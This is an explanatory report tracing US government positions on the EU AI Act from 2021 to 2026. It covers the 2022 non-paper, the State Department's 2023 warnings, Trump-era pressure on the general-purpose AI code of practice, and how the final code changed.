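# US Government Positions on the EU AI Act, 2021 to 2026

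## The draft AI Act and the first American objections, 2021 to 2022

The AI Act is a European Union law, in force since August 2024, that bans some uses of artificial intelligence and regulates others. It binds any company whose AI reaches users in the EU, and most of the companies that build the leading AI models are American. The Biden administration criticised the draft in papers it did not publish. The Trump administration has openly attacked the finished law, asking the EU to drop its rulebook for advanced models and suspend the rollout. Much of the dispute is commercial, because American firms must pay to comply and the maximum fines rise with their worldwide sales. In the early years, the dispute was also about whether American police and border agencies could keep working with European ones.

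### How the Act works

The Act sorts AI systems mainly by how people use them. The European Commission, the EU's executive, describes four levels. The Act bans some practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring and software that reads employees' emotions. High-risk systems are legal but heavily regulated. They include systems used in eight sensitive areas, such as hiring, law enforcement and border control, as well as safety parts of regulated products such as medical devices. Before selling a high-risk system, a company must manage its risks, set up logging, check the quality of its data and provide for human oversight. Chatbots and deepfakes must be disclosed as AI. The Act places no obligations on other systems, which an estimate made during drafting put at 85% of all AI systems.

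A large language model fits this scheme badly because it has no single use. The final Act therefore has a separate chapter for general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of tasks and be built into many products. Their providers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Providers of the most capable models have further duties because of "systemic risk", the Act's term for the large-scale harm these models could cause. They must test their models, assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

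A voluntary code of practice, which the Trump administration later fought, turns these broad duties into concrete measures. A provider can show compliance by following the code, but one that declines to sign must show it in some other way. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises compliance. Under the final text from the Council of the European Union, the office can demand documents, evaluate a model, and restrict it or withdraw it from the market.

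Fines for banned practices can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and fines for providers of general-purpose models can reach €15 million or 3%. A firm with annual sales of $200 billion would face maximum fines of $14 billion and $6 billion.

The Act's bans took effect on 2 February 2025 and its duties for general-purpose models on 2 August 2025, with the Commission's power to enforce those duties following a year later. The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026 for the sensitive areas and August 2027 for products, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028.

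The Act covers anyone who places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, including American companies with no staff or servers there. It also covers foreign companies whose systems produce output for use in the EU. In *The European Union AI Act*, a Brookings Institution policy brief written while the law was still a draft, Meltzer and Tielemans (2022) expected the law to affect AI regulation globally, both through this reach and through the "Brussels effect", the tendency of other governments to copy EU rules.

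Only the Commission can propose an EU law of this kind. The European Parliament, which citizens elect, and the Council, which consists of ministers from the national governments, then each adopt a position. Negotiators from the three institutions work out a common text in closed meetings called trilogues, and Parliament and the Council vote on the result. National governments take six-month turns chairing the Council and drafting its compromises; France did so in the first half of 2022 and the Czech Republic in the second. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. According to European Sources Online, the Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022 and Parliament on 14 June 2023, and negotiators reached a deal in December 2023. The final votes took place in March and May 2024. Foreign governments have no formal role in this process, but they can write to the participants.

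### A public welcome

The first American reaction was friendly. On the day the Act was proposed, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, wrote on Twitter that "The United States welcomes the EU's new initiatives on artificial intelligence" (EU Delegation to the United States, *EU-U.S. in the 'Pilot Episode’ of AI*, 2021). In November 2021 Lynne Parker, who ran the White House office coordinating national AI policy, went further and called the draft "a very good comprehensive approach that the U.S. should consider" (Reilly, *White House A.I. director says U.S. should model Europe’s approach to regulation*, 2021). Parker was answering a question at a business conference, and her office dealt more with research and education than with trade, so her remark is weak evidence of a settled government position.

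No official American objection to the AI Act itself is on the public record for 2021, though American trade associations and the White House both criticized EU technology policy that year. In June, the trade associations' *Multi Association Letter on EU Digital Policies* (2021) urged Sullivan and the president's chief economic adviser to "push back when European policies threaten American jobs". The White House complained to Brussels about anti-American technology policy, but that dispute, reported in The Irish Times' *US warns EU against anti-American tech policy*, was over the Digital Markets Act, a separate law on the power of large online platforms. As late as February 2022, Brookings' *The EU and U.S. are starting to align on AI regulation* pointed to new rules and appointments in Washington as signs of convergence.

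A month later the US government sent EU lawmakers critical feedback. The evidence for this is a single line in EURACTIV's *The US unofficial position on upcoming EU Artificial Intelligence rules* (2022), which reports on a later American document that repeated many of the ideas and much of the wording of that feedback. The feedback probably raised similar points, but it is unclear which of the later requests it included.

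### The October 2022 non-paper

The later document was a non-paper, an unofficial statement of views that does not formally commit the government. American officials sent it to the Commission and selected officials in EU capitals in October 2022. The US Mission to the EU in Brussels declined to comment when EURACTIV obtained a copy. Open Future, a European digital policy think tank, published the full text of the U.S. Government's *U.S. Non-Paper regarding the September 2022 Revisions* (2022) online.

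American officials objected courteously. They praised the EU's "thoughtful architecture" and endorsed regulation according to risk, but complained about scope, procedure and access. The law firm Mintz reported in *Foreshadowing Biden's AI Executive Order* (2023) that analysts generally read the administration's stance as "qualified disagreement". The State Department was blunter about economic harm in an analysis the following year. Some of the American requests would have helped companies sell AI in Europe, and others would have protected cooperation between governments. Press coverage tended not to distinguish between the two.

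### What Washington wanted for companies

Washington objected that the Czech draft's definition of AI still covered "hand-crafted rules-based systems", software that follows instructions a person has written out. It suggested the definition in US federal rules, which describes AI by abilities such as learning from data or performing tasks without much human oversight. The final Act moved considerably closer to this approach. The European Commission's 2021 proposal had defined AI by a list of programming techniques that included ordinary statistics. The final definition depends on whether a system "infers" from its input how to generate outputs, which is close to the definition of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. The preamble excludes software that only executes rules set by people, but the Commission still counts expert systems that reason from encoded human knowledge among the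 techniques covered.

**General-purpose AI.** The U.S. request on general-purpose AI involved the most money. Under the draft, the maker of any general-purpose system that might end up in a high-risk product would have had duties designed for high-risk systems. The U.S. Government objected that risk management under the Act means repeatedly assessing a particular use, and that suppliers often cannot see who is using their systems or for what. It said compliance would therefore be "very burdensome, technically difficult and in some cases impossible". It wanted the law to separate suppliers' responsibilities from those of the companies that turn their systems into high-risk products. It also wanted to remove any obligation on suppliers to share trade secrets with those companies.

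Corporate Europe Observatory's *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (2023) made the opposing case. It argued that few small companies will ever train such models themselves, so exempting the developers would place the obligations on European firms and leave the largest developers with little responsibility. Both sides had a point, since developers do not know how their models will eventually be used and customers have limited means of inspecting them.

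The final Act divides responsibilities roughly that way, and the US government got about half of what it asked for. Model makers do not take on the high-risk duties merely because a customer might build a high-risk product, and although they must inform customers, the Act protects their trade secrets. But they have a separate chapter of obligations, including risk management for the most capable models. The American argument about unseen uses is weaker against risk management, because a developer can test a model for dangerous capabilities before anyone deploys it.

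Washington wanted regulators to assess each system's threats, vulnerabilities, and the likelihood and size of possible harm, rather than treat a system as high-risk because of the area in which it is used. It also wanted companies to be able to appeal classifications they thought were wrong. EU legislators kept the list of sensitive areas but allowed a provider to conclude that a listed system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task. The provider must document that reasoning and register the system, and a system that profiles people always stays high-risk. This is a real concession to individual assessment, although the Czech draft had already contained an exception for systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision, and the Americans had welcomed it. The Act has no special appeal against classification.

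The draft let regulators inspect the source code of high-risk systems under two conditions. The US government wanted a definition of when access is "necessary", a right to object, and a role for the code's owner in the discussion. The final text changed little. The European Commission's *Article 74* requires a reasoned request and sets two conditions: access must be necessary to assess compliance, and tests and documents must have been exhausted or proved insufficient. It does not define "necessary", and the paragraph does not give the owner a right to appeal or to take part in the discussion. The US government got more of what it wanted on confidential material. It had asked for such material to be returned or destroyed after use, and the Act's confidentiality article requires authorities to delete data they no longer need.

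Under the AI Act, a company that follows the EU's official technical standards is legally presumed to comply. American officials wanted European bodies to be free to adopt standards written in the United States, in whole or in part, and objected to a draft clause that made "digital sovereignty" a goal of standard-setting. The final Act drops that phrase and requires participants in standard-setting to take existing international standards into account if these are consistent with EU values and interests. It does not automatically recognize American standards. American officials also asked that "like-minded international partners" be allowed to join at least a sub-group of the AI Board, the committee of national representatives that advises on applying the law. The Act reserves membership for EU countries and provides no seat for foreign governments.

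Among its smaller points in the non-paper, Washington wanted film-makers to be able to disclose deepfakes in the credits instead of captioning them on screen. The final Act allows artistic works to disclose deepfakes in a way that does not spoil the viewing. American officials also warned that products would reach the market late if certification bodies were not ready in time. EU legislators cited delays in standards and in the certification system when they postponed the high-risk rules in 2026.

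### What Washington wanted for security agencies

In its non-paper, the U.S. Government raised cooperation between governments before any concern about companies. The Act could apply to foreign authorities whose AI produced results for use in Europe, and the draft exempted them only for law enforcement under international agreements. An American border agency that shared a screening system's output with a European counterpart might therefore have to comply with the Act and disclose sensitive information to EU regulators. The officials wrote that in high-risk areas "many U.S. government agencies will likely stop sharing" rather than expose closely held methods. They asked for an exemption that covered border management and other government functions and did not depend on binding agreements, which would take years to conclude.

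The final Act met the second request. Its wording, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, exempts foreign authorities acting "in the framework of international cooperation or agreements", so they no longer need a formal treaty to qualify. The exemption still covers only law enforcement and judicial cooperation, not border management as such, and the foreign country must offer adequate safeguards for fundamental rights.

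Washington also asked that risk assessments modelled on forthcoming standards from NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, count as compliant "with respect to intergovernmental cooperation with other democratic States". The request applied to cooperation between governments, not to American companies seeking to satisfy EU law by following American standards. The final Act contains no such provision for governments or companies.

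American officials wanted the draft's exception for live facial recognition by police to require a "credible" threat instead of a "specific" one, so that agencies could cooperate on security at large public events. The final Act keeps "specific" for threats to life but has a looser test for terrorism, which requires a "genuine and foreseeable" threat of an attack. American officials had also asked for one rule across the EU, but the Act lets each member state decide whether to allow the practice.

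### The Council's position in December 2022

On 6 December, ministers adopted a Council position that narrowed the definition of AI and left the Commission to work out the rules for general-purpose systems later. Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that lobbying by technology firms and the "last-ditch push from across the Atlantic" appeared to have worked, but acknowledged that the Council's secrecy made this hard to establish. The sequence of events only modestly supports that conclusion, because the Czech government had begun narrowing the definition before the non-paper arrived and had itself proposed that the Commission tailor the general-purpose rules later. *AI Act updated position* (2022), from AmCham EU, the lobby for American business in Brussels, urged governments to back the Czech definition. Centre-right groups in Parliament also wanted lighter duties for the original makers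 of general-purpose AI. American pressure may have strengthened a position that already had European supporters, but no public evidence shows that it changed a vote.

That same month the EU and the United States agreed on a joint AI roadmap, acknowledging that they "may have different views on regulatory approaches", including on who should be responsible for assessing risk. The Council's postponement did not last long. OpenAI had released ChatGPT six days before the ministers met. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) recounts how the uproar over ChatGPT intensified a debate on general-purpose AI that members of the European Parliament had begun that summer.

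## The State Department's 2023 warning and how it has held up

### Parliament's new rules and Blinken's objections

After ChatGPT's release, members of the European Parliament added rules for companies that develop foundation models, the large models behind chatbots and image generators. One rule required a detailed summary of the copyrighted material used in training, according to *Europe’s Push to Regulate AI Accelerates*, an article from the Washington think tank CEPA. Rights holders could then see who had used their work and perhaps demand payment. The law firm Faegre Drinker, in its *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2023), called the duties Parliament voted for on 14 June 2023 "extensive obligations".

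Two weeks before that vote, American and European ministers met in Luleå, Sweden, for the Trade and Technology Council, a regular forum for economic cooperation. Secretary of State Antony Blinken objected to several of Parliament's proposals on generative AI at a meeting there with Commission officials, according to a Bloomberg story reprinted as Borneo Bulletin's *EU’s AI policy will only benefit ‘Big Tech’, US warns*. The story does not specify the proposals. In public, however, Blinken called the talks on AI "very intensive and, I think, productive", and the two sides promised a voluntary code for the years before any law took effect, as NY1's *U.S., EU working to develop voluntary AI code of conduct* (2023) reported.

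The Biden administration had not settled on a view. Bloomberg's *ChatGPT Risks Divide Biden Administration Over EU's AI Rules* (2023), which relied on unnamed people involved in the discussions, reported that some White House and Commerce Department officials supported the EU's strong measures, while national security officials and some in the State Department thought aggressive regulation would put the United States at a competitive disadvantage. The disagreement left the Americans without a coherent response in Sweden, so Blinken's objections are better evidence of his department's view than of the whole government's.

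### The analysis that Bloomberg disclosed

On 6 October 2023 Bloomberg reported that the State Department had recently sent European officials a written analysis of the Act, including a line-by-line edit of some provisions. The department did not publish the documents, and the public knows them only through Bloomberg's quotations and paraphrases. Both the department and the Commission declined to comment.

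Most of the analysis concerned Parliament's version. American officials complained that some of its rules relied on "vague or undefined" terms. They also objected that Parliament was regulating how companies develop models, when the risk lay in how people use them. The October 2022 non-paper had made similar arguments.

The officials made three economic predictions. Compliance costs would favour companies that could afford them and hurt smaller ones. The rules would hamper "investment in AI R&D and commercialisation in the EU", because training large language models is already expensive. The law also risked weakening productivity growth, "potentially leading to a migration of jobs and investment to other markets". Any of these could come true without the others. For example, small firms might give up while large ones invest more, or investors might move their money from European AI to European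 property without jobs moving abroad.

The claim about large firms depends on compliance being a fixed cost. Suppose testing and documenting one hiring tool costs €300,000, whoever sells it. A start-up with annual sales of €3 million would spend 10% of its sales on compliance. A company with sales of €30 billion would spend 0.001%, or 0.1% if it sold a hundred such tools. The start-up might have to raise its prices or stay out of the market, leaving the large company with fewer competitors. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) had already noted that higher barriers to entry might make profits more secure for the firms that succeed in the EU. The argument is weaker where duties grow with the size of the firm or the model, and it does not apply to a small firm that sells nothing the Act regulates.

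The argument was slightly odd for American diplomats to make, since most of the large firms that stood to gain were American. But the diplomats were writing to Europeans, so they had an obvious reason to stress European losses.

The exchange was less hostile than the predictions suggest. One of Bloomberg's sources said the US offered the comments in a spirit of cooperation and that some EU governments had raised the same concerns about Parliament's text, as had European businesses. TNW's *EU’s AI Act will hurt smaller companies, US warns* (2023) quotes a June letter in which executives of large European companies warned that the draft "would jeopardise Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty". Bloomberg also reported that some American officials had begun to look more favourably on binding rules as developers and ethicists warned of AI's dangers.

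### Biden's executive order

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October, just over three weeks after the disclosure. Mintz had expected an order built on voluntary guidelines for testing. Much of the order consisted of instructions to federal agencies, on a schedule that *The U.S. Plans to 'Lead the Way' on Global AI Policy* (Raul and Mushka, 2024) called an "aggressive timeline". But it also required companies training a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to tell the government about the training and share the results of their safety tests.

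That requirement is hard to reconcile with the State Department's complaint about Parliament, because a threshold based on training computation picks out models by how companies develop them, before anyone has used them. The remaining difference was mostly in enforcement. The order gave no agency a power like the AI Office's to pull a model from the market, and it set no fines based on turnover. It was also easier to undo. President Trump repealed it in January 2025, whereas changing the AI Act takes a vote of both Parliament and the Council.

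EU negotiators had the order in mind during the final talks, according to New America's *What Should U.S. Policymakers Know about the AI Act (So Far)?* (2023), but that does not establish that the order changed the Act.

### What the final Act did about the concerns

Meyer (2023) reported in *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* that by late November 2023 the EU's three biggest countries were resisting binding rules for foundation models, and the Commission had suggested a compromise aimed at the most powerful ones. The final Act also limits its extra duties to the most capable models, generally those above the 10^25-operation threshold.

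The threshold answers part of the worry about small firms, because most of them could not raise enough money to train models at that scale. *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath, 2026) cites a count by the research group Epoch AI of 12 developers that have probably crossed the threshold, seven of them American and one European. The heaviest duties therefore fall mainly on companies that can afford them. The State Department did not persuade the EU to regulate use instead of development, but a numerical threshold does avoid vagueness.

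Under the European Commission's *Article 62*, smaller companies get training, lower fees for official assessments, and priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where companies test systems under an authority's supervision. The AI Office must also supply standard templates. KIBV (2026), the German AI Association, objected that the original support left out mid-sized companies. The Digital Omnibus, the EU's 2026 amendments, extended much of the support, including simpler technical documentation, to firms with fewer than 750 employees and no more than €150 million in turnover.

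Small companies get less consistent relief on fines. For most breaches, their maximum fine is the lower of a fixed sum and a percentage of turnover, instead of the higher. The text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that this exception covers only fines under Article 99. The European Commission's *Article 101* covers fines for providers of general-purpose models and applies the higher limit to firms of every size.

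| Maximum fine for breaching | Small firm, €10 million in sales | Large firm, €200 billion in sales |
|---|---|---|
| A ban | €700,000 (7% of sales) | €14 billion (7%) |
| High-risk duties | €300,000 (3%) | €6 billion (3%) |
| General-purpose model duties | €15 million (150%) | €6 billion (3%) |

A small model developer could thus in theory be fined more than a year's sales. The Commission must keep fines proportionate, so a penalty near that ceiling is unlikely for a small firm. But investors have to consider the worst case, and on this point the law itself is harsher on small firms than on large ones, much as the State Department feared. The 2026 amendments did not change the rule.

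### Have compliance costs favoured large firms?

The Act's high-risk duties, which account for most of the published cost estimates, do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Companies have spent money preparing, but almost every published cost figure is a forecast.

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), a paper on how companies might get around the Act, repeats estimates of up to €400,000 to bring some systems into compliance and up to 17% in added development costs. ICLE, an American research centre that promotes free-market policy, also used the €400,000 figure in a filing that urged the US Trade Representative to list the Act as a trade barrier. Both figures are upper estimates, and ICLE was arguing a case. But ACT, a trade group for app developers, notes in *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026) that the Commission's own impact assessments also put the cost for a single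 high-risk product in the hundreds of thousands of euros.

ICLE takes its estimate for large firms, an average of $15.2 million a year, from the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta. For a company the size of Microsoft, with annual revenue of about $282 billion, that would be roughly 0.005% of sales. A firm with €10 million in sales and one high-risk product costing €400,000 would pay 4%. The estimates measure different things and come from interested parties, but the gap is so wide that large errors in either estimate would not close it. This supports the State Department's view of who would feel the costs most.

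The number of small firms that will pay is much less certain. The Commission first expected 5% to 15% of AI systems to count as high-risk, while ICLE cites surveys of developers that put the share at 33% to 50%. Developers may misread the categories, and those who dislike the law have some reason to assume their systems are high-risk. Small firms also tend to lack lawyers who could tell them which category their systems fall into. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) examines the tools that have emerged to fill this gap.

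American business groups have meanwhile made the opposite argument. Nagrath, who writes for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues that American firms bear a disproportionate share of the costs because they supply so many of the regulated models and systems. She adds that fines based on worldwide turnover count revenue unrelated to AI. In *AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership* (Heather, 2025), the US Chamber of Commerce told Congress that lighter duties for small firms in the draft code of practice might be "meant to bolster European firms at the expense of U.S. tech companies". Heather testified a month after the Trump administration sent Brussels its own objections to the code.

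The State Department warned in 2023 that the law would be too hard on small companies, and by 2025 the main US business lobby was objecting to provisions that made it easier on them. Both complaints can be accurate, since large firms pay more in total and small firms pay more relative to their sales, but they require opposite remedies. ICLE's further claim that the costs will shield established European firms from American challengers is hard to reconcile with Nagrath's figure that American chatbots receive more than 95% of European chatbot traffic.

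Nobody has yet measured whether small firms are leaving the market or declining to enter it. The first Commission report that must cover new entrants, including how many are small, is due in August 2028.

### Has investment in the EU fallen?

The best recent figures are consistent with the State Department's prediction but are only weak evidence for it. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) finds that venture capital for AI in the 27 EU countries has not risen back above its 2021 level. Totals for all of Europe can hide this. IT infrastructure accounted for 65% of European AI venture capital in 2025, mostly because of a single combination of investor and country, but for only 28% within the EU. A few very large deals make up most AI investment worldwide, so one data centre can change a year's result.

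The year 2021 is also a high baseline, because interest rates were close to zero and venture capital was at a record high almost everywhere. The Commission proposed the Act that April, which makes it difficult to separate the effect of investors anticipating the law from the effect of the later rise in interest rates.

Heather also compares countries, but one of his examples is Britain, which had left the EU and had no equivalent law. He cites Stanford University's AI Index, which put private AI investment in 2024 at $109.1 billion in the United States and $4.5 billion in the United Kingdom. In generative AI, American investment already exceeded that of China, the EU and Britain combined by $21.8 billion in 2023, before the Act was law, and the gap widened to $25.4 billion in 2024. Something other than the Act explains most of the American lead, though the Act may have added to it.

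*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* judged the evidence from the GDPR, the EU's 2018 privacy law, "weak, inconclusive" on whether the AI Act would stifle innovation and small firms. In its proposal for the Digital Omnibus, the European Commission acknowledged that late technical standards and guidance risked "significantly increasing the compliance costs" and slowing innovation. That acknowledgment concerns how the EU was implementing the Act and does not quantify lost investment.

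### Have jobs and products gone elsewhere?

The prediction about migration has the least evidence, and the Act's design gives companies only a limited reason to move. The Act applies to any company that sells in the EU, wherever its engineers work, and it exempts research and development before a product reaches the market. A company that moves its laboratory from Paris to Boston and keeps its French customers still has to comply, although ICLE argues that a firm doing the same AI research in the United States or Japan would face "no comparable burden". Companies that use high-risk systems in European offices have somewhat more reason to move, because the Act covers them as users. Heather told Congress that the law was "likely to shift even more AI innovation and investment away from Europe", but did not say how many firms or jobs had left.

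Companies can avoid the Act by not selling in the EU, and delayed products are the most visible sign of that. ICLE lists delays to Apple Intelligence, Google's Gemini and Meta's AI features, and estimates the lost revenue at hundreds of millions of dollars. It attributes these delays to the AI Act, but other laws were involved. Apple publicly blamed the Digital Markets Act, and Meta paused its AI assistant in 2024 after a request from Ireland's privacy regulator. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models did not begin until August 2025. Meta also withheld an advanced model from the EU, citing regulatory uncertainty, which could refer to the AI Act, privacy law or both. Meta may also have wanted to put pressure on the EU over these laws.

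## The Trump administration's campaign against the code of practice, January to August 2025

### Public attacks on EU technology law

The Biden administration had argued against the AI Act mostly in unpublished papers. President Trump and his officials attacked EU technology law in public from their first week in office, but did not name the AI Act in their early speeches and orders.

On 23 January 2025 Trump complained to the World Economic Forum in Davos, by video link, about the billions of dollars that the EU had won from Apple and Google in court and, he thought, wanted from Facebook. In the transcript, *Remarks to the World Economic Forum* (2025), he calls this "a form of taxation". In the same answer he objects to VAT, the trade in cars and landing fees at European airports, but he does not bring up AI rules. Bloomberg's *US pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook* later presented the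 "taxation" remark as a comment on the EU's tech regulations, although the Apple case concerned unpaid Irish taxes rather than a technology law.

On 11 February, Vice President JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry" (Vance, 2025, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*). He said America would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws on US tech companies". The European laws he criticised by name were the GDPR and the Digital Services Act, which governs how online platforms handle illegal content and disinformation. He also argued that established firms ask for safety rules to protect their own position, which resembles the State Department's 2023 warning that the AI Act would favour large companies.

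AP's *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025) treated Vance's speech as a rebuke to Europe, and the United States did not sign the summit's joint declaration. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, defended the AI Act in Paris as replacing 27 sets of national rules with one, and also promised to cut red tape. The Commission was already talking about simplification before the administration made any known request about the Act.

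Ten days after Vance's speech, Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs over foreign taxes and fines, *Defending American Companies and Innovators From Overseas Extortion* (White House, 2025). It does not mention AI. Its instructions begin with digital services taxes and also cover online content moderation, customs duties on electronic transmissions and foreign regulation more generally. The accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Issues Directive to Prevent the Unfair Exploitation* (White House, 2025), lists the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act as laws that would face scrutiny.

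Trump did not mention the AI Act, but his memorandum is broad enough to cover it. He promised to respond whenever a foreign government's "tax or regulatory structure" placed a discriminatory or disproportionate burden on American companies. He told officials to consider regulations that could inhibit those companies' growth and any policy that could make them jeopardise their intellectual property. A fine of 3% of worldwide turnover might count as a disproportionate burden, and a developer could object on intellectual property grounds to handing over technical documents. Trump also ordered a process for American businesses to report foreign rules that hurt them disproportionately, which a company could use to complain about the AI Act.

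The AI Act appeared in the 2025 National Trade Estimate, the US Trade Representative's yearly report on foreign trade barriers. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, compares that edition with the previous one in *Trump's USTR Puts America First* (2025). The 2024 section on European digital rules covered the Digital Services Act, transfers of personal data and a proposed law on electronic privacy. The 2025 edition added the Digital Markets Act, and the AI Act as what NetChoice calls "a new compliance burden". NetChoice credits the new administration with the change. That is more convincing for the Digital Markets Act, which the EU had adopted in 2022, than for the AI Act, which was not yet law when the 2024 edition came out.

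A listing puts a foreign law on an official list of trade grievances but does not impose a tariff. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, said the AI Act and other policies did not belong on the list and urged the Trade Representative to leave them out of the next edition. When USTR (2026) announced that edition on 31 March 2026, it did not mention the Act and stressed the barriers that Trump's trade agreements were removing.

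### How experts drafted the code

The administration's first known request about the AI Act concerned the code of practice. The Act called for the code to be finished by 2 May 2025, three months before the duties for general-purpose models began. In September 2024 the Commission appointed 13 independent experts to write it, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament.

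The experts led four working groups, published drafts and revised them after each round of comments. About 1,000 people from companies, universities and campaign groups took part. The opening consultation drew 427 submissions, the first draft 354 and the second 336. The experts also met the companies that make general-purpose models in separate workshops.

The American letter concerned the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025), which came out in March 2025. The draft set out 18 commitments, of which two applied to all providers of general-purpose models and 16 only to those whose models posed systemic risk.

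Under the code's transparency chapter, a provider would describe its model on a standard form and keep the form up to date. It would pass relevant information to companies building on the model and, on request, to the AI Office. Providers of open-source models were exempt unless their models posed systemic risk.

EU law lets rights holders forbid companies to mine their work for data. Each provider would adopt a copyright policy and use up-to-date technology to detect and respect these refusals. Under one of the draft's six copyright measures, providers that used data gathered by others would make reasonable efforts to find out whether the collectors had respected them.

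Providers of the most capable models would write down in advance how they would assess and control systemic risks. They would start assessing each model during development, identify the large-scale harms it might cause, and estimate how likely and severe each was. Before release, they would decide whether the risk was acceptable. In most cases, outside experts would also have to assess the model.

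Critics, including large American companies, said the draft went beyond the Act. They were right on some points. The Act's preamble mentions independent outside testing only "as appropriate", and its copyright provision does not mention checks on other people's data collection. But the early start to risk assessment had a basis in the Act, which requires providers to address systemic risks that stem from development. In 2023 the State Department had objected to regulating development, but by 2025 the experts could not drop the early start without departing from the law.

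The experts had already begun to simplify the code. Their third draft dropped the performance indicators included in earlier drafts, and they told participants not to expect the indicators in the final version.

### The April letter

*US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models* (Bertuzzi and Whitford, 2025), published by the news service MLex on 25 April 2025, reported that the US Mission to the EU had written to the Commission and several European governments. Bloomberg published its own account, citing people familiar with the matter. The letter is not public, so its contents are known only from these two reports and other outlets' summaries.

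Both outlets report that American officials opposed adopting the code in its current form. The claim in Bloomberg's headline, that Washington wanted Europe to "ditch" the rulebook, is stronger. Opposing the current form leaves room for a revised code. PYMNTS's *Trump Administration Pushes EU to Delay AI Regulations* (2025), which summarises Bloomberg's reporting, says the Americans offered to send technical experts to explain their position.

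Bloomberg, paraphrasing an unnamed source, reported that the officials found the code excessively burdensome and had concerns about the AI Act as a whole. Agence Europe's *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice* put "excessively burdensome" in quotation marks, as if it came from the letter. The published accounts do not show which commitments the officials objected to or what they wanted instead. The 2022 non-paper, by contrast, listed its requests one by one.

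According to the same source, the officials also made a much bigger request, that the EU pause the Act's entire phased rollout unless it addressed American concerns. The Commission could not have agreed to this alone, because the starting dates are part of the Act and only Parliament and the Council can change them. It could have held back the code, but the duties for general-purpose models would still have begun on 2 August, leaving American developers with the same law and less guidance on how to comply.

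The day before the letter became public, a White House spokesman called new EU fines on Apple and Meta under the Digital Markets Act a "novel form of economic extortion" (MLex, *US says EU's malicious targeting of American firms*, 2025). There is no evidence that the fines prompted the letter. It may have been sent before them, since Bloomberg reported only that the US Mission had contacted the Commission "in the last few weeks".

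### The response in Europe

Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that the letter had arrived, and Agence Europe reported that the Commission would not back down on the code. The 2 May deadline then passed without a final text. An AI Office official quoted in Kroet's *US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official* explained that the Commission had received several requests to keep the consultations open longer, but did not say who had made them.

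The same official saw no sign that American companies were "pulling back because of a change in the administration" and described them as very proactive. The official wanted those companies to sign and so had a reason to sound confident, but most of the large developers did sign that summer. MLex's *US critique of EU's AI code of practice is helpful* reports the view of a scientist, identified in the headline only as a "top AI scientist", that the experts should treat the letter as helpful suggestions for improving the code.

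Other Europeans thought the experts had already conceded too much. In March, eight politicians who had helped negotiate the AI Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. They included Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators. They objected that the third draft made it optional for companies to assess many risks to fundamental rights and democracy, because they believed the Act required those assessments.

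At the end of April, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl accused technology companies of weakening the rules on advanced AI. According to Kroet's summary of their report in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, fifteen American companies were invited to dedicated workshops with the experts, while campaigners, publishers and small firms could mostly just vote on questions in an online tool. Regnier replied that all participants had had the same opportunity to engage through the same channels. That is hard to reconcile with the third draft, in which the experts list separate workshops for providers. The workshops had a practical purpose, since providers would have to follow the code, but they did give those companies better access.

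In June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that a few leading American companies had received bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. Nemitz had recently retired as a senior Commission official. They argued that some in the EU had come to measure the code's success by how many big companies signed it, which allowed companies to demand concessions in return for signing. They also suggested that refusing to sign had become a way for companies to show support for the Trump administration. To address this, they pointed out that the Commission could give the code general validity even if the companies refused to sign.

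Pressure for a delay also came from inside Europe. In early July the chief executives of dozens of large European companies called for a two-year pause in parts of the Act. Regnier told reporters on 4 July that there would be "no pause". He was responding most immediately to European business, but his answer also rejected the American request. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) says the general message from EU industry was that both the Act and the code went too far. Stratfor (2025), a political risk firm, still predicted on 29 July that internal and American pressure would probably force the EU to delay or amend the Act.

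### What changed in the final code

The Commission published the final code on 10 July, more than two months late. Dawn reported that European technology firms and some large American ones had wanted Brussels to slow down.

| | Third draft, March 2025 | Final code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments | 18 | 12 |
| Standard documentation form | Yes | Yes |
| Copyright measures | Six, including checks on data gathered by others | Five, without those checks |
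| Wider risks to fundamental rights | Optional to consider | Providers must consider them when identifying risks |
| Outside testing of the most capable models | Required, with exceptions | Required, with exceptions |

The drop from 18 commitments to 12 exaggerates how much the code changed, because the experts merged several commitments. For example, they moved outside testing from its own commitment into the rules on risk analysis. Although the drop looks like a response to the charge that the code was burdensome, the experts had been shortening the text before the letter became public.

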